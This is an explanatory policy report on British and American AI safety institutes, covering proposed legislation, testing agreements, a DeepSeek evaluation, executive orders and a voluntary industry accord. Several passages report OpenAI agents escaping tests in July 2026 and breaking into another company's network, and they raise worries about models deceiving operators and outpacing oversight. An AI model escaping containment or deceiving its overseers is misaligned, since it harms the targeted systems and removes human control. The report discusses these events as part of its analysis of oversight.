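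Like Labour, the Commons science committee thought a law might be necessary. Shortly before the election, the committee and its Conservative chair, Greg Clark, urged the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if existing regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. Computer Weekly reported that the MPs were also worried by reports that the safety institute could not get access to some of the models developers had agreed to let it test.

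Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that the bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. It would also make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The obligations would have helped testers get access to models, and the new status would have made the institute harder to close or reorganise, but neither would have let it block a release.

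In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By June they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and planned to introduce it in the next parliamentary session. A witness told a parliamentary committee that even the consultation had reportedly slipped "into the new year".

Ministers began to describe a different approach. When asked in October 2025 about making pre-deployment testing compulsory, Narayan described the institute's voluntary work with developers. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that regulators should oversee nearly all AI in the settings where people use it, so that the medicines regulator deals with a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator with a lending model. This approach leaves out the general-purpose model underneath both products, although the manifesto had promised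 rules for the few companies that build such models.

In a House of Lords debate that June, one peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said those calling for action included the Pope, the head of MI5 and the founders of Anthropic.

The institute has no statutory duty to report to Parliament, because it has no act of its own. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute's staff. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained in a September letter published by UK Parliament that the institute had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The institute gave evidence in October. A statute could have settled the matter by requiring an annual report and hearing.

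### The powers ministers already have, and one they want

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers write some AI safety rules without another act, though they had not used this power by October. According to Rough, the power particularly concerns illegal AI-generated content, so a rule against chatbots that generate child abuse images would fit it well. Ministers would find it much harder to use the power to make Anthropic give testers an unreleased model to measure its hacking ability, and the company could ask a court to strike down such a rule.

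Britain may gain a second power through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October the government had proposed a new clause giving it "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passed the clause in that form, Britain would have an information power over frontier developers without having debated a frontier AI bill. Enforcing it against a company in California would still be difficult.

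Ministers have given the clause little publicity. When the UK Prime Minister's Office summarised the bill on 30 November, it listed tougher security rules for health, energy and water services, new coverage of data centres and IT providers, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. It did not mention inspecting AI developers. The deadline would help officials learn of an attack on a hospital, but a developer whose model misbehaved in its own laboratory might have no attack to report.

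### Ten gaps

After AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real computer systems in the summer of 2026, MPs began pressing for a law. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah cited the escape of several OpenAI agents that July and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

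Byrne's committee opened its own inquiry on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute and senior officials appeared last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs agreed their report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Much of the criticism came from the government's own party, because Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's 11 seats.

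The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each. The right-hand column below gives the kind of legal backing that seems most likely to close each gap.

| Gap | What can happen now | Backing that could close it |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Each company sets its own limit | Limits in law, or a duty on ministers to set them |
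| No statutory power to get models | A company can refuse the testers | Information power |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The public has to trust the company's results | Information power and developer duties |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | A company can use a dangerous model internally for months | Developer duties |
| No required safety evidence before release | A company can launch first and explain later | Developer duties |
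| No compulsory incident reporting | A company can keep an accident quiet | Developer duties |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The company has the last word | Stopping power |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A company can publish model weights that nobody can recall | Stopping power or developer duties |
| Poor liability and redress | An injured person may have nobody to sue successfully | Changes to civil law |
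| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An employee who speaks up may lose their job | Changes to employment law |

Most of the gaps concern what developers must do, and any competent public body could enforce those duties. The list does not include the institute's lack of a statutory basis, although Kyle had promised in 2024 to deal with it. An act that only gave the institute a permanent legal basis would leave all ten gaps open.

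The committee argues that cooperation on access, incidents and stopping power may fail when it matters most. A company has little reason to hide a safe model from testers, but it has good reason to say less if it has just had an embarrassing accident or believes the testers are wrong. A voluntary scheme therefore works best for the models that worry people least, and a legal duty would make the most difference for the rest.

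The MPs also argued that the institute's job should be kept separate from a regulator's because its success came from voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent, and both needed protection. They wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". For example, a tester can estimate that a model would help a novice through six of the ten steps needed to make a poison. But whether six is too many is a political question, which unelected technical staff have no special authority to settle.

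The committee thought no single law would be enough. It suggested combining targeted rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wanted regulation flexible enough to keep up with the technology, which is hard to reconcile with clear limits that companies can plan around.

The report's title reflects the economic argument that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. The committee cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and put the possible gain at up to £38 billion of extra output a year. At the lower end of the OECD's range, the same calculation would give about £12 billion. These figures estimate what Britain might gain from using AI widely, but they are not evidence that a frontier law would increase that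 use.

### The human rights committee's different concerns

Two months earlier, a committee of MPs and peers had also called for an AI bill, for largely different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee was worried about sexual deepfakes, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause, and cameras that scan faces in public without consent.

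Few of these harms depend on a frontier model. A simple facial recognition system can misidentify someone, and the AI Security Institute would have no reason to test it. The institute had also dropped bias from its published research areas by the time the committee reported.

The committee also objected to large developers passing liability on to their customers. If a council buys a system to detect benefit fraud and it wrongly flags a tenant, the tenant can complain to the council. But the council cannot inspect the model, and its contract may stop it from recovering the cost from the developer. The committee wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

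*Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the regulator the committee wants, a single independent body set up by statute that would write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. The committee also pointed out, in agreement with Byrne's committee, that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or keep a dangerous one off the market.

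The two reports could still lead to different kinds of bill. A law for a handful of frontier developers could be short and would need a few dozen specialists to enforce, while a law covering every employer, police force and landlord that uses AI would be far larger and would overlap with existing rules on discrimination and data protection. Ministers wanted a more comprehensive bill in 2025, which caused more delay.

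### The institute's letter and the four principles

In their letter of 29 November to the prime minister, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that AI's capabilities might outpace human oversight. They saw evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

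According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

This warning affects what a law would have to cover, because a company can use a model internally to help build its successor long before offering the model for sale. Compulsory testing at release would come too late to catch the problem. Of the committee's ten gaps, the lack of controls on training and internal use is the closest to what the directors described. It is also the hardest for Britain to close, since most of that work happens in American laboratories.

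On 30 November Burnham put his four principles to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, and Byrne published them in full. People should be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps by working inside the laboratories. And AI should be a force for good, with the most capable models in the hands of people who will use them well.

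Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would go along with them. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that some people in the laboratories had told him that intervention was needed. A company that wants governments to intervene may still prefer to choose what its evaluators publish.

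The four principles do not commit the government to legislate. Burnham called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" ahead of Britain's G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham would chair, and promised to pass the cybersecurity bill, but it did not promise a frontier AI bill.

Two of the principles would be hard to put into practice without a law. "Report incidents rapidly" means little unless someone defines an incident, sets a deadline and can act against a company that misses it. Independent experts can check a developer's work only if the developer gives them access.

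### The case against a British law

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a clearer answer the following weekend, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He also warned the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

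A serious objection to a demanding law is that developers might launch late in Britain or stay away, which would leave British companies and public services to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks without the best tools. According to Burnham, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The objection that developers might leave the British market is weaker against a law that only required companies to keep promises they had already made. A developer that voluntarily gives the institute its models would gain little by abandoning British customers to avoid a legal duty to do the same. An incident-reporting rule would be even less of a burden. Reynolds is right that no law would make the risks go away, but the same is true of speed limits and every other safety law. His view that no one country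 could pass such a law is also hard to reconcile with the clause Smith described, which would let Reynolds's own government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

Narayan had claimed at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

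Lawyers told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is usually up to the owners to sue, and a developer can avoid the problem by buying licences. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the photo agency Getty Images, which sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The same territorial limit undermines Narayan's argument, since the models that worry the institute were mostly trained abroad and British copyright law did not stop them.

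The better case for waiting combines Reynolds's point about access with uncertainty about what a law should require. Even the institute's directors were unsure how quickly the danger would grow. Parliament might write a test into law that became obsolete within a year, and a failed national law could make an international one harder to negotiate. In the meantime, the institute would keep doing useful work. This argument would be stronger if ministers had said what evidence would change their minds.

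### Who should hold the powers?

Supporters of a law disagree about what to do with the institute. ControlAI, a campaign group, would make it the regulator. The institute's staff already know how to test frontier models, and few people elsewhere in government do. If they found that a model could shut down a water company, they could stop its release the next day, without first having to explain the finding to another agency, whose officials might need weeks to understand it.

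The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, had identified the same weakness that July. It complained that the national institute was "disconnected from regulatory action", which left a gap between finding a risk and preventing it. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a different remedy, a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identified harm.

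*From Turing to Tomorrow*, the history of British AI policy, also recommends a new regulator for the most advanced AI development. It would be principles-based, meaning that the law would state the result developers must achieve and the regulator would judge whether they had achieved it. For example, the law might require a developer to keep its model from giving serious help to bioterrorists. One company might do that by removing certain papers from the training data and another by monitoring users, and the regulator could accept either. A detailed rule about filters would probably be out of date by the time anyone was prosecuted under it.

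That flexibility gives the regulator wide discretion. A small developer would find it hard to know beforehand whether it had done enough, and a large one could spend years disputing the regulator's judgment. A new regulator would also need experts and would probably try to hire them from the institute.

A smaller option is to give a minister or an existing regulator the power to demand models and change nothing else. The institute would do the testing as it does now. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already has strong powers to demand information from online platforms, so Parliament would not have to design the power from scratch. The law could be short, and companies that already cooperate would barely notice it. But a company that disagreed with the institute's findings could still release its model.

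All three options would introduce some compulsion, and the main fear is that companies would be less candid with the institute, and that it would lose staff and work more slowly. The risk to candour is clearest if the institute becomes the regulator. At present, a company engineer who notices something odd a week before a launch can ring the institute's testers and ask for a second opinion. If the testers could cancel the launch, the company's lawyers would want to approve the call, and might decide that the odd result was not worth mentioning.

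A law would do less damage to candour if it let the minister demand access to a model but gave another body the power to stop it. A company's engineer could still worry that the institute would pass information on, but the institute already does so when national security is at stake. Candour also has limited value if a company can withdraw altogether. That September, the institute did not get access to Anthropic's newest model.

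The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. The institute has attracted good researchers for less than private-sector pay, partly because the work is interesting, and they might dislike spending their time on enforcement notices and witness statements. But guaranteed access to every frontier model would strongly attract people who want to study them, and an institute that repeatedly lacked access to important models would probably lose staff.

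How much a law would slow testing depends on which decision it covers. A company that stands to lose a large sum from a blocked release will want a hearing and may go to court, so a regulator has to gather its evidence carefully. An institute could slow down if its tests had to stand up in court. If a separate regulator decided whether to block a release, the institute could still send an early warning after a few days and follow it with more thorough work.

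### How air accident investigators manage without making rules

Aviation has long kept accident investigation separate from rule-making. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) can enter a crash site, take possession of wreckage and flight recorders, and summon witnesses. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, which are jobs for the Civil Aviation Authority. The AAIB publishes safety recommendations, and recipients have 90 days to say what they will do or explain why they will do nothing.

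The investigators' only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, and the law supports this by protecting what witnesses tell them. After the Shoreham air show crash of 2015, in which 11 people died, the High Court let the police have film from inside the cockpit but refused to give them the pilot's statements to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Investigators can therefore have the power to compel evidence and still get candid answers, provided that the law limits what others can do with the evidence.

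Separating investigation from regulation also lets investigators criticise the regulator. In 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told the Federal Aviation Administration to re-examine the assumptions it accepted about how pilots would respond to several alarms at once. If one agency had both approved the aircraft and investigated the crashes, its staff would have been judging their own decision. An AI institute that licensed models would have the same problem if it had to investigate a disaster that one of them caused.

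The NTSB, which also investigates railways, shipping and roads, has long said that recipients adopt just over 80% of its recommendations. That figure calls for some caution because it includes cases where the recipient found an acceptable alternative, and experienced investigators may avoid recommending changes they know will be rejected. It also doesn't show how long the changes took. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, investigators asked for systems to make such tanks less flammable, but regulators didn't require them until 2008.

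Nobody can calculate a similar figure for the AI Security Institute, because it does not publish its recommendations to developers or what became of them. It could publish both without a new law, leaving out details that would help attackers. A 90-day deadline for replies would be too long for frontier AI, where a company may release two or three models in that time, but a deadline of a week or two before launch might work.

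The comparison with air accident investigation fails in two important ways. Air accident investigators usually begin after a crash, when there is wreckage to examine and no doubt that something went wrong. The institute mostly tries to predict harm, so a developer can argue that its tests are unrealistic. An international treaty also gives the country where a plane crashes the right to investigate, and involves the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft. If an American model caused a disaster in Britain, no equivalent treaty would oblige the United States to share the evidence.

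The most important difference is that the Civil Aviation Authority can turn aviation investigators' recommendations into rules that every British airline must obey. Airlines know this when they decide whether to accept a recommendation voluntarily. The 80% figure comes from a system with a strong regulator, so it does not show that an investigator can manage without one. Britain's AI institute cannot compel evidence as aviation investigators can, and it has no regulator to receive its findings.

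## The American institute: from safety to national security

The American safety institute began with no more legal power than the British one. The Biden administration set it up after the president's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's staff develop ways to measure things, and other agencies usually decide how to act on the results.

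Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute survived, but it was absent from the Paris summit three weeks later.

### Two changes of name

In late May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of the press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) dropped "safety" from the name and announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported.

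Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), thought the core mission was continuing under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

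In August 2024 NIST described the institute's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists testing models and developing guidelines as part of the mission. But the testers now focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also compare American models with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems.

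A controlled trial can demonstrate the risk from a model that helps a novice make a nerve agent, but the risk that a future model might deceive its operators is much harder to demonstrate. CAISI hasn't dropped such concerns entirely. Its recent guidance still covers incidents that happen while companies are training and evaluating models.

Under its current mission statement, CAISI is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty that would look odd in a safety institute's founding document. If its testers found a flaw in an American model that European regulators were already investigating, this duty would favour withholding the finding from them, even though another part of the mission would favour sharing it.

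The institute was renamed a second time in autumn 2026. On 29 September Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). CAISI then became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This time the new name reflected the president's vocabulary, and no change of duties was announced.

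### Money, leaders and legal basis

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that calls the centre "tiny". If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

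In April 2026 Collin Burns lost his job as the institute's director within days of getting it. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Trump's New AI "Tsar" Has Already Resigned*, relayed a Washington Post report that officials had pushed Burns out because he used to work at Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026).

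His successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. He gave no public reason. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Control has been moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

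ABC News described the new reporting line as informal. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

No act of Congress establishes CAISI, so there was little to stop any of this. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A statute could fix the centre's duties and the process for appointing its director, but it would not necessarily protect the budget, which Congress would still have to approve.

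### How the agreements work

The institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST's testers access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

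CAISI partly filled that second gap on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated their earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. The announcement does not specify which clauses changed, but the 2024 agreements covered "a range of risk areas", while the new ones concentrate on national security and on how American AI compares with foreign AI.

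Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Specialists from other parts of government may join in, many of them giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. For example, a government weapons specialist might recognise that a model had solved a difficult step in making a bomb, and CAISI could warn the developer without explaining why that step was difficult. NIST describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary.

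By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The total includes tests done after release, so it does not show how often the centre tested a model early enough to affect its launch.

CAISI also gets help from private testers. In February 2025 it agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations. The first result was DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both legitimate and dangerous uses, which Scale published in October 2026. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the test data private to prevent gaming.

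Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

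### One evaluation in detail: DeepSeek V4 Pro

Since 2025, CAISI's main public reports on named models have covered Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own results showed it about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI concluded that it was about eight months behind.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports the model's results on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Six of these results appear below with those of two American models.

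| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
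| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the American models on the last three tests but trailed them badly on the first three. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so developers had less chance to train their models on the questions.

CAISI combined the scores using a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

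CAISI scores models' ability in points, and every 200 additional points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI chose the tests for its evaluation before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made a Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check for mistakes in its setup. A similar mistake had lowered the score Singapore's testers measured by more than six percentage points in the network's first joint exercise.

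The eight-month figure still depends on CAISI's choices. CAISI gave five fields equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, while mathematics had three, so the two weak results probably counted for much more than the strong mathematics scores. The hacking score is also an estimate from a sample of the tasks. Britain's institute, which looked only at cyber skills, put the same model four to seven months behind.

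CAISI reported one result that favoured DeepSeek. The model was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In May 2026 CAISI was still the industry's main point of contact for testing. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave the most sensitive part of that job to other agencies. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) confirms the date, though some accounts date the order to May, when he had planned to sign it.

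The order set a deadline of 60 days, or 1 August, for two tasks. One was to produce a classified set of tests to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", but must first consult several officials, including the national cyber director.

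The second task was to create a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company could also work with officials to choose those partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and power networks.

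The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public release. Earlier drafts had a 90-day window, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

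Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (also called the Defense Department) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials believed Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

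Syzov, citing CNBC, noted that CAISI was also missing from the agencies named in July when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The centre's mission covers "unclassified evaluations", so the work is now roughly divided, with the NSA handling the most secret cyber tests and CAISI the rest.

One good reason to give the NSA this job is that its staff know a great deal about real cyberattacks. Another is that secret tests are harder to game. But secret tests also prevent a developer from calculating whether its model will count as covered, so it has to ask the government. This gives officials an early view of the model, even if the model turns out not to be covered.

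The order also specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A company that declines to take part does not violate the order and faces no fine under it.

That clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits what officials can do under that section of the order, but another provision preserves the powers departments already have under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the clause if an official treated the voluntary framework as compulsory.

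The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the scheme as "voluntary in form" but noted how much government machinery it created. The Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer might refuse to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short. The order also provided no new money.

Outsiders can't check how officials have dealt with these problems. On 9 September a group of AI policy organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential.

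### Was CAISI told to stop publishing?

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing its reports. Ted Budd, a senator from the president's Republican Party, responded in *CAISI Letter* (2026) by asking Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish again where possible. He argued that CAISI's work on Chinese models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

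In November the Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's website shows that this is too sweeping. It lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the Wall Street Journal's story, along with a joint evaluation with the British institute, draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks, and advice on preparing for incidents.

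*Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026) cites the joint evaluation, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked why CAISI no longer published findings about censorship and propaganda in Chinese models.

CAISI covered censorship when it tested earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI's report on V4 Pro, published a month before the Wall Street Journal's story, covered only capability and cost, so the centre's publications may already have been narrowing.

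The claim that officials told CAISI to stop publishing comes from a report in an established newspaper, and no official has released a written instruction. If there was one, it did not end all publication. The lack of public information about American models is a bigger problem. CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations by May, but its recent reports contain far more about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models than about those of OpenAI's or Google's.

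### The September accord

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the six companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The Straits Times added that the controls should protect against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

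*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. It said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

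The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled the minimum standards. They could still spend January learning how each company operates. But a company that chooses its auditor first may also try to influence what the auditor checks.

Publicly traded companies also pay their own auditors, but the law sets what a financial audit must cover, and a regulator can punish an auditor who does it badly. The accord has neither protection. If an auditor reported that a company could not reliably shut down its own agents, nothing announced so far would force the company to act or publish the finding.

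CAISI has no announced role in the audits or in setting the minimum standards. This is surprising, because it is part of the federal standards agency and has just written guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. The standards might draw on that guidance, and CAISI's testers could check whether a company's controls worked in practice. For now, the government has a small team of specialists who test models, and a separate promise that companies will hire someone else to inspect them.

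### How voluntary is the system?

A company can lawfully refuse a testing agreement, the 30-day review or the accord, but whether it feels free to do so depends on how it expects the government to respond. In 2026, developers saw several indications of what that response might be.

| Date | What officials did | Form | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding export directive | Disabled both models for everyone |
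| By 26 June | Held talks with OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | Request | Limited the release to approved partners |
| September | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers for a time | Request | Neither would comment |

The order against Anthropic came only ten days after Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), in which five Democratic senators questioned the administration, gives the clearest account of how it worked. The Commerce Department invoked a rarely used export power to bar foreigners from using two models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it had to switch off both models worldwide, for Americans as well.

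Officials first cited an undisclosed national security concern, which they later described as a narrow jailbreak. After private talks, the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Syzov reported that Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on the same day that Anthropic regained part of its access. OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models for two weeks and could reasonably have wondered whether refusing would lead to an order. It may also have shared the government's concerns, so its cooperation does not prove that it felt threatened.

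There is a case for letting officials act this quickly. If testers discover that anyone can use a model to hack hospitals, a law that requires a month of hearings would help little. The senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network, which strengthened the case for emergency powers.

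But emergency powers usually come with some rules about when officials may use them and how to challenge their decisions. The senators asked what standard the administration applied, which legal powers it relied on, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also wanted to know whether officials had asked developers to change their models while raising the prospect of export controls. A company would have strong reason to comply with such a request, and there would be almost no public record of it.

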